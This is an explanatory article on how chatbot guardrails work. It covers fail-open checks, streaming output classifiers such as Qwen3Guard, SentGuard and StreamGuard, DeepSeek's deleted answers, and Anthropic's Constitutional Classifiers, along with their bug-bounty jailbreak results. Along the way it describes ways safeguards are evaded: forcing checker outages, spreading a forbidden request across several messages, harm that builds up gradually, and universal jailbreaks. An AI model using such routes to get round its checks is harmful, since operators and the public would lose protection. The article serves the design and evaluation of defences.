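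Commercial products differ in what they do when a check fails. Guru's jailbreak check fails open, meaning that the system assumes a message is safe if the detection service is unavailable. With LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models, a request fails if the program can't reach Amazon's guardrail service (*Bedrock Guardrails*). Microsoft advises Azure developers to check the filter's results for an error, because an error can mean that the answer wasn't filtered.

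Suppose a checker fails once in 1,000 calls and one draft in 100 breaks a rule. Over 15,000 questions, failing closed would withhold about 15 answers from users, nearly all harmless. Failing open would let those 15 answers through unchecked, with only about a 14% chance that any broke a rule.

The calculation that makes failing open look sensible assumes that failures happen at random, but an attacker may be able to cause one or take advantage of a long outage. A government also has more to lose from one offensive answer than from asking 15 people to try again, especially when they can still read the guidance on its website. Failing open is easier to defend in a workplace tool whose users are known employees.

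A check can also be useless without reporting an error. Amazon's guardrails include a test of whether an answer agrees with a reference text. By default, LiteLLM sends Amazon only the answer and no reference text, so this test never blocks anything. An operator who looked only for failed calls would think the test was working.

### Results from the pilots

GDS ran two public pilots before the launch. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 508 jailbreak attempts across both pilots, all of which the guardrails stopped. That is about 1.9% of questions if each attempt was a single question.

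This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the chatbot can't be jailbroken. If the 508 attempts were independent and typical of future ones, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At the pilots' rate of attempts, that would mean up to about 110 successful jailbreaks per million questions. GDS could also count only the attempts it recognised. In *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), GDS acknowledges that testers had already jailbroken the system internally and that it might happen again.

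The pilot report gives no figure for harmless questions or answers that the guardrails blocked, although the team had singled out false positives in 2024 as something to watch. GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope, so if blocked answers count as unanswered, the guardrails wrongly blocked at most about 12% of those questions. The true share is probably much lower, because the chatbot also fails to answer ambiguous questions.

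GOV.UK Chat was accurate in 90% of the answers it gave, up from 76% in the earliest tests. GDS counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the requirements for published government content, and many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. If the 90% applies equally to questions within scope, about 79% of those questions received an accurate answer.

The output check can't be expected to catch most of the remaining errors. An answer with the wrong tax deadline may contain no personal data, no political rhetoric and nothing illegal. GDS instead puts links to the original guidance under each answer and reminds users to check it.

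Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. Users found this acceptable, but they were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers. They also liked seeing the beginning of an answer before the chatbot had finished writing it. GDS is considering showing answers this way, but it would have to redesign some of the guardrails, because an answer must currently pass the output check before the user sees any of it.

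### How other platforms report a block

GDS runs its own checks, so it can choose the format of the verdict. A company that uses a cloud platform's built-in filter has to accept the platform's format, and the formats of the two largest platforms differ considerably.

Sample code in *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock* shows that Bedrock replaces the answer with the operator's prewritten message and adds the stop reason "guardrail_intervened". In an example from *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, a guide by the business software company Infor, the message is "Blocked due to policy violation.", and separate fields record that the problem was violence in the question, not in the answer.

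This means even a very simple application will show the user something sensible. But an application that doesn't check the extra fields can treat the message as a real answer. A program that summarises customer complaints might file "Blocked due to policy violation." as the summary of a complaint.

Azure OpenAI treats a blocked question as an error. In Microsoft's sample program, the service returns the code "400 Bad Request", and the program has to catch the error and display a message. An application that doesn't handle the error can crash. If the filter cuts off an answer that is already streaming, the request counts as successful, as it does with Claude, and the stop reason is "content_filter". If the application doesn't check the stop reason, the user may see half an answer with no explanation.

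A false positive makes poor error handling more noticeable. In *Azure OpenAI API* (2026), the developer dw-eastwind reports that a routine product search in a quotation system for industrial safety equipment returned the 400 error. The customer had done nothing wrong, and the message "bad request" would not help them much. "Please try again" would be little better, because the same words would probably fail again.

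A prewritten reply can also mislead an AI agent, which might carry on with its task as if it had received an answer. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* describes a system that avoids this by reporting a block to the agent as an error, so that the agent's software records the step as failed. This doesn't work when the block comes partway through a streamed answer, because the system has already started to send a normal reply.

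### Who decides what the user reads

The application determines what the user is told after a classifier returns its result. The checking model in GOV.UK Chat might return the rule numbers "3, 4", but GDS's software determines whether the user sees the names of those rules or a general message. The application also has information that the classifier usually lacks, such as the language of its menus, whether there is a helpline and whether the user is a customer or a programmer.

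Some platforms give the application more detail when a guardrail intervenes. The gateway from the software company WSO2 returns the guardrail's name, the reason it intervened, and whether it blocked the request or the response. The application can use these details to ask for a reworded question, try another route or write a suitable message.

A guardrail can also record what it finds without changing the text, which AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls detect mode. At the strictest setting, the guardrail would block text even when confidence that the text is violent is low. An operator can run that setting in detect mode first, count the false positives and relax the filter before any user sees a blocked message.

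Slack, the workplace messaging service, usually has an AI model write a reply that guides the user towards a safer topic, instead of using a fixed one. If someone asks its assistant to name their most unproductive coworker, the assistant declines and may suggest another question. Such a reply can fit the situation much better than GOV.UK Chat's single message, but it is new model output and could itself be wrong or unsuitable, whereas a fixed text needs approval only once. Researchers have tested in experiments how much the wording matters to users.

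### What happens to the blocked turn

Language models don't store a conversation between turns. The application resends the earlier messages with each new one, so its developers have to decide whether to include a message that the guardrail blocked.

As with Claude, if a flagged message stays in the chat, a guardrail that rereads the whole history can block every later turn. Suppose each chat has ten user messages, each with a 0.5% chance of being wrongly flagged, and a flagged message is flagged again every time the guardrail reads it. Across 1,000 harmless chats, a guardrail that reads only the newest message will wrongly block about 50 turns, while one that rereads all the user's messages will block about 270.

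Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, avoids this when it uses Amazon's guardrails by replacing the blocked message in the history with text that developers can choose. A short placeholder is better than deleting the message, because if the user next asks "Why not?", the model needs a record of the block to interpret the question.

Strands Agents also has a setting that checks only the latest user message, which is faster and cheaper in long conversations but gives the guardrail less context. A user can spread a forbidden request over several messages that each look harmless, and the guardrail may miss it if it checks them one at a time. It makes more sense to replace messages that the guardrail has already blocked and keep checking the rest of the conversation together.

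A block can also fail if the blocked message stays in the history. *Blocked messages*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a check that stopped a forbidden message from reaching the model. But the message stayed in the saved conversation, and Cursor sent it to the model with the user's next question, so a password in the message would have leaked one turn later.

The history sent to the model can be separate from the records staff use. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Integration* describes a chatbot that blocks harmful content before it reaches the stored chat history. This protects privacy, but unless the operator keeps a separate log, nobody can check whether the block was a mistake. GOV.UK Chat discards questions in which it detects personal data and keeps the others for staff to review, which seems a reasonable compromise.

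## Qwen3Guard and SentGuard: stopping a reply while it is being written

Unlike GOV.UK Chat, most chatbots show an answer while the model is still writing it, which makes it harder to check the output before the user sees it. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds to write, so checking the whole answer first keeps the user waiting at least that long. If the system instead checks and shows one 25-token sentence at a time, the first words appear after about half a second.

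The operator can also show the text immediately and check it afterwards, but then the user reads some of any prohibited text before the filter catches it. In Azure's optional mode, the filter's verdict can come about 1,000 characters late, so the user could see roughly 250 tokens of prohibited English text, or five seconds of writing at 50 tokens per second.

### Judging an unfinished answer

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the task of a streaming check. The model answers a message *x* with the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. At each step *t*, the classifier receives *x* and the text up to *y*ₜ. It returns a judgement ("safe" or "unsafe") and an action ("continue" or "block"), and the first "block" ends the answer.

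Not every design runs the classifier at every step. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, describe the choice as a schedule. An ordinary output check runs once, at step *n*. A token-by-token check runs at all *n* steps, and a sentence-by-sentence check runs wherever a sentence ends. In each case, the system blocks the answer if

P(unsafe | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ) ≥ *η*,

where *η* is the threshold.

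More frequent checks can stop a harmful answer sooner, but false flags add up, as they do over a long chat. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, a 500-token answer checked at every token would have a 39% chance of being stopped by mistake. If the same answer were checked only after each of its 20 sentences, the chance would be 2%. The gap would be smaller if false flags tended to cluster.

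Classifiers trained on finished answers also do worse on unfinished ones, as Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Judgment to Interference*. On Yu and colleagues' own test set, the ordinary version of Qwen3Guard judged finished answers very well, with an F1 of 0.953. When it judged the same kind of answers sentence by sentence, it stopped 45.4% of the safe ones at some point, and Llama Guard 4 stopped 27.1%.

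To address this, Li and colleagues collected 29,000 pairs of questions and answers with detailed labels, and trained a classifier on labels for individual tokens as well as for whole answers. Token labels are hard to get because people can usually agree that an answer is harmful but often disagree about which word made it so.

### Qwen3Guard: a verdict on every token

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard is a language model with two small classifiers attached to its last layer. One classifies the user's message, and the other classifies each token of the answer as the chatbot produces it. Both use Qwen3Guard's usual three labels.

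The model saves its computation on the earlier text, so it reads each token only once. The ordinary version has to reread the answer from the beginning at every check. The Qwen Team simulated this by resubmitting the whole answer so far after every 32 tokens. For a 512-token answer, that means 16 checks and 4,352 tokens of reading, more than eight times the length of the answer.

The developers labelled the tokens automatically. They took an answer already labelled unsafe or controversial, cut it off after each token in turn, and had several language models complete it in different ways. The ordinary Qwen3Guard then judged the completed answers. If it judged at least 85% of the completions from one cut unsafe or controversial, the last token before that cut became a candidate for the point where the answer turned harmful.

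This procedure alone would place the boundary too early, because some models write harmful continuations to almost any beginning. The developers therefore also had a much larger model classify the unfinished text based only on what was already written. The first token that failed both tests marked the boundary. They labelled everything before it safe and gave everything after it the label of the whole answer.

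To reduce stray flags, the system stops an answer only after two flagged tokens in a row. Using whichever of strict or loose mode scored better on each test set, the largest streaming model averaged an F1 of 0.811 on English answers. This is slightly below the 0.839 averaged by the ordinary version, which reads the finished answer.

The evidence that Qwen3Guard flags unsafe text promptly is weaker than it looks. The Qwen Team had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 harmful answers, and Qwen3Guard's first flag fell in that sentence almost 86% of the time. But Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) note in *Predict, Don't React* that the marked sentence was the answer's first sentence in 91% of cases. A classifier that flagged the first sentence of every answer, harmful or not, would therefore have scored higher.

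Another 569 examples included the reasoning that some models write before they answer. This reasoning is long and informal, and the classifier caught the unsafe content within 128 tokens in only about 67% of cases. At 50 tokens a second, 128 tokens take about 2.6 seconds.

### A harmless sentence with an alarming beginning

Wang and colleagues give "how to overdose" as an example of text that can trigger a streaming check too soon. The classifier may block the answer at "overdose" even if the answer is about preventing overdoses.

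Suppose a parent asks how to store medicines with a toddler in the house, and the chatbot starts to write: "Here is how to overdose-proof your medicine cabinet: fit a lock and keep tablets in their original packaging." The table shows invented scores for a token-by-token classifier with a threshold of 0.5.

| Text so far | Score |
|---|---|
| Here is how to | 0.02 |
| Here is how to overdose | 0.85 |
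| Here is how to overdose- | 0.70 |
| Here is how to overdose-proof | 0.10 |
| The complete sentence | 0.01 |

A system that acts on a single flag would stop at "overdose". Qwen3Guard, which requires two flagged tokens in a row, would stop one token later, at the hyphen. If the chatbot's model treated "-proof" as a single token, the score would drop in time for the answer to continue. The outcome would therefore depend on how the model splits words into tokens, which is unrelated to safety.

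The false stop also leaves the parent with "Here is how to overdose" and an intervention message, which together look far worse than the complete sentence would have.

A good classifier would take the parent's question into account and might never score "overdose" so high. But the example shows why developers have looked for ways to give the classifier more text before it decides.

### SentGuard: releasing one sentence at a time

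SentGuard waits for the end of a sentence before checking it. The chatbot's tokens go into a buffer that the user can't see, and the system splits them into chunks at punctuation marks. While the chatbot writes the second chunk, SentGuard checks the first. If the first is safe, the user sees it, and SentGuard then checks the first two chunks together. The parent would see all of the advice about the medicine cabinet, a moment later than with no check.

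The delay is small because the two models work at the same time. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, an average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the chatbot for every check would add 576 milliseconds to the answer. With the buffer, the checks added 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because each check except the last finished before the next chunk was ready. At 320 tokens a second, the chatbot wrote chunks faster than the classifier could check them, and the delay rose to about 103 milliseconds.

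At 50 tokens a second, the user would see the first 10-token chunk after about a quarter of a second. Few people would notice that delay, so it is hard to justify showing unchecked text just to save time.

To train SentGuard, Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a set of 62,000 complete and partial conversations. Some came from an existing safety dataset. For the others, the researchers generated potentially harmful questions and had language models write both safe and unsafe answers. They then cut the answers off after different sentences, most often near the first unsafe one, and labelled each fragment safe, uncertain or unsafe.

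The table compares SentGuard with the largest streaming version of Qwen3Guard. The first figure is the share of harmful answers that the classifier caught within their first two sentences. The second is the share of safe answers that it wrongly stopped at any point.

| Test set | Qwen3Guard, streaming | SentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 76.6% / 10.8% | 83.5% / 7.9% |
| Safe-RLHF | 92.0% / 15.3% | 98.3% / 15.2% |
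| XSTest | 89.7% / 3.8% | 92.3% / 4.6% |
| WildGuardTest | 52.8% / 4.0% | 88.7% / 4.5% |
| StreamSafe | 36.9% / 12.6% | 89.8% / 4.8% |

On average, SentGuard catches 90.5% of harmful answers and wrongly stops 7.4% of safe ones. Its results on StreamSafe overstate its performance because it was trained on the same kind of data. With StreamSafe excluded, SentGuard caught 90.7% of harmful answers within two sentences, compared with 77.8% for Qwen3Guard. Both wrongly stopped about 8% of safe answers, so SentGuard's advantage doesn't come from stopping answers more readily overall.

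However, the measure counts sentences from the start of the answer, even when the harm begins later. If an answer turns harmful in its fifth sentence, stopping it there counts as too late, while stopping it in the second sentence counts as a success. Some of SentGuard's lead could come from flagging answers before they contain anything prohibited.

A more capable model isn't necessarily better at stopping harmful answers early. Without special training for the task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 66% of the harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly stopped 18% of the safe ones. Training on partial answers seems to matter more. When Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard only on finished answers, the share of harmful WildGuardTest answers it caught within two sentences fell from 88.7% to 61.3%. The comparison doesn't include false stops, so it's unclear how much of the difference reflects a stricter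 classifier.

Early stops also save the operator money. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard stopped the model after less than 5% of a harmful answer on average, which avoided generating about 450 tokens. The saving was only 64 tokens on BeaverTails, where the answers are shorter.

A buffer can't protect against harm that builds up slowly. For example, a reply might list six steps, where the first five look like ordinary chemistry and only the sixth reveals what they produce. SentGuard judges everything written so far, so it could block the sixth step, but the user would already have the first five.

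### StreamGuard: forecasting where the text is heading

Kavumba and colleagues' classifier, StreamGuard, estimates whether an answer is going to become harmful. It can therefore stop an answer that announces bomb-making instructions before the first instruction appears. Formally, it estimates

*V*(*x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ) = the expected harm score of the finished answer,

averaged over the ways the text could plausibly continue.

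The researchers couldn't compute this average exactly, so they estimated it from samples. For each unfinished answer, four language models wrote four continuations each, and the ordinary Qwen3Guard scored the 16 results between 0 and 1. The average of those scores became the training target. For "Here is how to overdose", in reply to the parent's question, perhaps only one of the 16 continuations would be harmful. If it scored 1 and the others scored 0, the target would be about 0.06.

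This keeps the classifier from learning that a word like "The" is dangerous because it once began a dangerous answer. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also score partial answers by how they may end, but Kavumba and colleagues note that Anthropic trained them on the label of the finished answer rather than an average over possible endings.

Of the Qwen Team's 813 harmful answers, StreamGuard stopped 92.6% by the end of the marked sentence and 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. The largest streaming Qwen3Guard stopped 89.9% by that point and 2.2% later, and missed 7.9%. As before, a guard could score 100% by stopping every answer immediately. But StreamGuard did not catch more harmful answers by raising more false alarms, at least on XSTest. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of that set's harmless answers, many of which contain alarming words, compared with 4.6% for Qwen3Guard.

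Using the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average raised timely stops to 95.1%, but also raised false positives to 6.8%. Using the lowest score reduced timely stops to 82.5% and false positives to 4.1%. An operator who chooses the lowest score therefore gives up a lot of protection for a very small reduction in false stops.

Kavumba and colleagues timed their classifiers at 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. A chatbot writing 50 tokens a second produces one every 20 milliseconds, so a classifier can check each token before the next one appears. The training labels are also easy to reuse for other models, because they mark stretches of text rather than one model's tokens. A version built on a small Gemma model from Google missed only 3.5% of the harmful answers.

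StreamGuard relies on Qwen3Guard to judge the sampled continuations, so it may learn some of Qwen3Guard's mistakes. Forecasting also makes a wrong stop harder to explain to the user, because the blocked fragment may break no rule and the only evidence against it is what other models wrote when they continued it.

### FreoStream: a second check before the stop

FreoStream also looks ahead, but only after an ordinary streaming check flags a token. Wang and colleagues used the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard for that check and built a second classifier on the same model. The second classifier writes a short prediction of how the answer will continue, reasons about the text and the prediction together, and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

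In the medicine example, the first classifier might flag "overdose". The second would probably predict advice about locks and packaging, and overrule the flag.

The researchers tested this on four sets of harmless questions about sensitive subjects, with GPT-4o writing the answers. Qwen3Guard alone led to refusals of 28.4% of the questions on average, and FreoStream reduced this to 7.2%. It also reduced the success rate of four kinds of jailbreak from 17.2% to 12.5%. With DeepSeek-R1 as the chatbot, refusals fell from 19.4% to 9.4% and successful jailbreaks from 8.6% to 6.4%.

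The second check accounts for nearly all the reduction in refusals. Without it, the refusal rate with GPT-4o was 28.7%, and slightly fewer jailbreaks succeeded (12.0%). The second check therefore lets through many more harmless answers and only a few more harmful ones. The better protection against jailbreaks came from extra training of the first classifier.

One of the four test sets of harmless questions comes from the same collection as some of the training examples, and two of the four jailbreak methods appeared in training. The results also improved on the other sets and methods, so this overlap can't explain all of the improvement. The refusal rates are higher than the false-stop rates in the SentGuard table partly because Wang and colleagues chose questions that tend to provoke refusals.

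The second check takes time because it may write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and the chatbot keeps writing in the meantime. If the check took two seconds, a chatbot writing 50 tokens a second would produce another 100 tokens. The operator would have to hide them until the check finished or risk showing the user more of a harmful answer.

### Rolling back instead of stopping

The Qwen Team also tested a system that lets the answer continue after a flag. It deletes the last part of the unfinished answer, which is still in a hidden 40-token buffer, and has the model try again up to five times with guidance towards a safer reply.

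The researchers used a small Qwen model and a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. The share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a larger Qwen model, which also rated the answers as more useful. Users would have waited an average of 70 extra tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. In ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are rare, the average delay would be much shorter.

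This is probably the least disruptive response to a flag for the user, because the conversation continues and no fragment appears on screen. But about one answer in seven was still unsafe, so an operator would need to block answers that fail every attempt.

### DeepSeek's deleted answers

DeepSeek's app is still the best-known example of retraction. In early 2025, it deleted answers about Tiananmen Square, Taiwan and other subjects. Fortune reported that when asked about the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang, the app wrote several paragraphs on human rights violations, then replaced them with the same stock message.

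The app still did this in August 2025, according to MRC Free Speech America's *CCP Censors AI Chabot DeepSeek* (2025). The American campaign group asked it about a protest over school bullying in China on 4 August. The app wrote a long account, including a timeline and a passage on government censorship, then erased it. The protest was at most ten days old, so the check probably did more than look for a fixed list of historical events.

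There seems to be no published test of whether the app still retracts answers in late 2026. An undated report, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, found that DeepSeek and two other Chinese chatbots, Ernie and Qwen, strictly followed official positions. The tests used accounts set to New York and questions in simplified Chinese, so the restrictions were not limited to users in China. The finding doesn't establish how each app enforces the restrictions today.

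A deletion shows that the chatbot's model was able and willing to answer, because language models only add tokens, so some other part of the system must have removed the text. When the censorship is inside the model, the model evades the question or refuses to answer. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's models, put 10,030 politically sensitive prompts to DeepSeek-V3. In 12.9% of cases, the model gave a stock reply that was positive about China and didn't properly answer the question. It refused outright in 0.5%.

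DW saw similar behavior when it tested DeepSeek. The chatbot answered a question in Chinese about Taiwan's political parties with only official slogans, and it did not answer three other questions. Users may mistake a slogan for the model's best answer, but when an answer vanishes, they learn that the subject is forbidden and roughly what the operator wanted to hide.

Retraction also doesn't keep the information from anyone prepared to capture it. MRC Free Speech America captured the full answer about the protest before it disappeared, and Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* describes a user who did the same with an earlier answer by recording the screen. Even without a recording, someone who reads four words a second would read about 40 words in the 10 seconds a 500-token answer takes to appear.

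How much this matters depends on the violation. If a chatbot insults someone or invents a rumour about them, deleting the text at least makes the user less likely to copy and share it. But a user who takes a screenshot of working instructions for a weapon still has them after the text is deleted. Deletion also can't undo what a program has already done with the text, such as when an agent runs commands as they arrive.

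Removing text from the screen doesn't necessarily remove it from the conversation. In a test by the NZ Herald, DeepSeek deleted several of its answers. When the tester then asked, "Are you sure?", the chatbot returned to an earlier question about the Uyghurs and stood by its original answer. The model evidently still had access to the question, and perhaps to the deleted answer. A retracted answer, like a blocked message, therefore needs a placeholder in the chat history.

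## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: from two separate checks to one staged check

Deleting instructions for a weapon doesn't help once someone has read them, so a guardrail against this kind of harm has to stop the answer early. It also has to work against people who are trying to get past it. Anthropic developed its Constitutional Classifiers for this purpose. The published versions cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not everyday matters such as insults or erotica.

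Their main target is the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, argue that an untrained person would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. If each of ten steps had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because if it works for one step, it probably works for the others.

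### Training data from written rules

Constitutional Classifiers are named after their "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describes both forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives a shorter example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

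The researchers use language models to turn these rules into training data. One model, which never had the usual training to refuse, writes questions in every category, then writes both harmful and harmless answers. A second model removes any refusals. Software creates more examples by translating the existing ones, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks. Finally, the researchers add harmless questions from contractors to reduce false positives.

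Unlike Llama Guard, a Constitutional Classifier learns its policy during training, so changing the rules requires retraining it. However, language models can generate most of the new training examples.

The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones because, without them, the classifier might learn to flag anything that mentions a toxic chemical. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a classifier that anyone can download, takes the same approach and gives each forbidden category its own set of harmless examples that fall just outside it.

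### The 2025 system

The first system used one classifier to read the user's message and a separate one to read the answer without the question. The output classifier was a streaming check that estimated, after every token, the chance that the finished answer would be harmful.

Let *z*ₜ be the classifier's raw score after token *t*, and let σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which converts a raw score into a probability. During training, the prediction after token *t* was

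*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) σ(*z*ₜ) + ω · (the highest σ(*z*) up to token *t*).

The highest value so far matches how the system is used, since one high score ends the answer and later low scores can't restart it. But training on it alone is unstable, because only the highest-scoring token affects what the classifier learns. The weight ω therefore started at 0 and rose to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

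Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype that put protection ahead of convenience, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten answers in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, so the company could not have released it.

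A software bug let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. The researchers traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to this bug.

The next version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds, and covered only chemical weapons. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. One limit allowed false positives on at most an extra 0.5% of the longer conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

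Anthropic tested this version with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The share that succeeded fell from 86% with no classifiers to 4.4% with them. Running the model took 23.7% more compute with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers measured the 86% using only prompts that had worked on a model without safety training, so it is not the share of attackers who would succeed against an unguarded Claude. In a sample of prompts from the human participants, only 14% succeeded against Claude's safety training alone, 2% after the researchers added the prototype's input classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even a model without safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of these prompts, probably because participants had changed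 the questions so much to get them past the classifiers.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the system for a week. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total on the challenge. They had an advantage over real attackers because an automatic grader showed them when an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

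In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a blog post about the research, Willison (2025) objects to the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a method that works on only some of the questions also exposes a gap. The objection is fair for experts, since someone who already knows nine steps of a process needs an answer only about the tenth. A count of universal jailbreaks is a better measure of the danger from novices, who were Sharma and colleagues' main concern.

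### Judging the question and answer together

Anthropic kept paying people to look for weaknesses. In May 2025, participants moved on to the classifiers protecting the new Claude Opus 4, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). Further testing showed that checking the user's message and the model's reply separately missed harm that was visible only when the two were read together.

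*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the question alone. Then, as the model writes, it checks each new batch of tokens together with the question and the answer so far.

This needed no special training because the existing input classifier was already good at judging whole exchanges. But it was larger than the old output classifier, so using it to read the answers too increased the compute needed for the checks by 50%.

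To compare the systems, Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. This measure partly addresses Willison's objection, since an attack can count without working on every question. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

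### Escalating instead of refusing

Nearly all traffic to a chatbot has nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of it wastes compute. A cascade sends everything through a classifier that needs little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, which used a fast test to reject most candidates.

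A flag from the lightweight classifier leads to a second check, not a refusal, so a false positive uses some computing power but doesn't bother the user. The operator can therefore set a low threshold, and needs to, because an attack that the lightweight classifier misses never reaches the better one. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks.

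In the cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the better, second one, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, checking 100 exchanges takes about 33 units in the first stage and 10 in the second, or about 43 in total instead of 100. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade reduced the compute needed for the checks by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier.

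Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the cascade, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of these attacks worked on all eight questions. However, experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty results reflect only what participants found, and a well-funded attacker might be more like the outside experts than the participants.

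The lighter classifier accounted for about 77% of the total compute because it had to read everything, so making it more efficient could save more.

### A probe that reads the model's activations

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model uses them to choose the next token and then normally has no further need of them. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes these numbers as its input:

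*p*ₜ = σ(*W*ᵀψₜ + *b*).

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and *b*, and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Training finds the values of *W* and *b*. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, probes worked best when they used activations from every layer.

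A probe adds little computation because it reuses activations that the chatbot's own model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a model's activations are also much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. But a probe's weights fit only one model, so the company has to train a new probe for each new chatbot model.

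### Smoothing over 16 tokens

Like other token-by-token checks, a probe could stop an answer over one stray score, so the researchers trained it on the average of the last 16 raw scores:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

If one token scores +8 and the other fifteen score −4, the average is (8 − 60) / 16 = −3.25. That means a probability of harm of about 4%, so the answer continues, even though a score of +8 on its own means a probability above 99.9%.

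Harmful text should keep scoring high, which soon raises the average. If the scores jump from −4 to +8 and stay there, the average rises above zero at the sixth token, about an eighth of a second later at 50 tokens a second. Averaging is a more gradual version of Qwen3Guard's rule that two tokens in a row must be flagged. Much longer windows made the probe worse.

In live use, the system replaces the 16-token average with a running average, which mixes the previous average with the newest score, so it needs to store only one number. If the newest score has a weight of 1/16, a score of +8 after a long run of −4s again gives an average of −3.25.

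### A loss that tolerates harmless beginnings

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a probability at every token. Two answers might begin with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory equipment, and only one of them go on to describe a weapon. Training that treated all tokens equally would push the probe towards giving that harmless paragraph a 50% probability of being harmful.

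Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. The loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce, is

loss = Σ *w*ₜ · ℓ(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)), with *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ).

The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and ℓ is the standard penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave the correct label. The softmax formula for *w*ₜ makes the weights add up to 1. A small τ concentrates the weight on the highest scores, and a large τ spreads it more evenly. The researchers used τ = 1.

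For example, suppose an exchange has only three smoothed scores: −3, −3 and +3. The softmax weights are about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995.

| The exchange is really | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe did well because it scored the beginning low and the harmful part high. Equal weights would still penalise it heavily for the low scores, while softmax weights hardly penalise it. If the exchange is harmless, the +3 is a false alarm that could have stopped a good answer, and softmax weights penalise it nearly three times as much as equal weights would.

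When the researchers left out both the smoothing and the softmax weights, more attacks succeeded than in any other version they compared. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best, letting through about 1.4% of a set of recorded attacks.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

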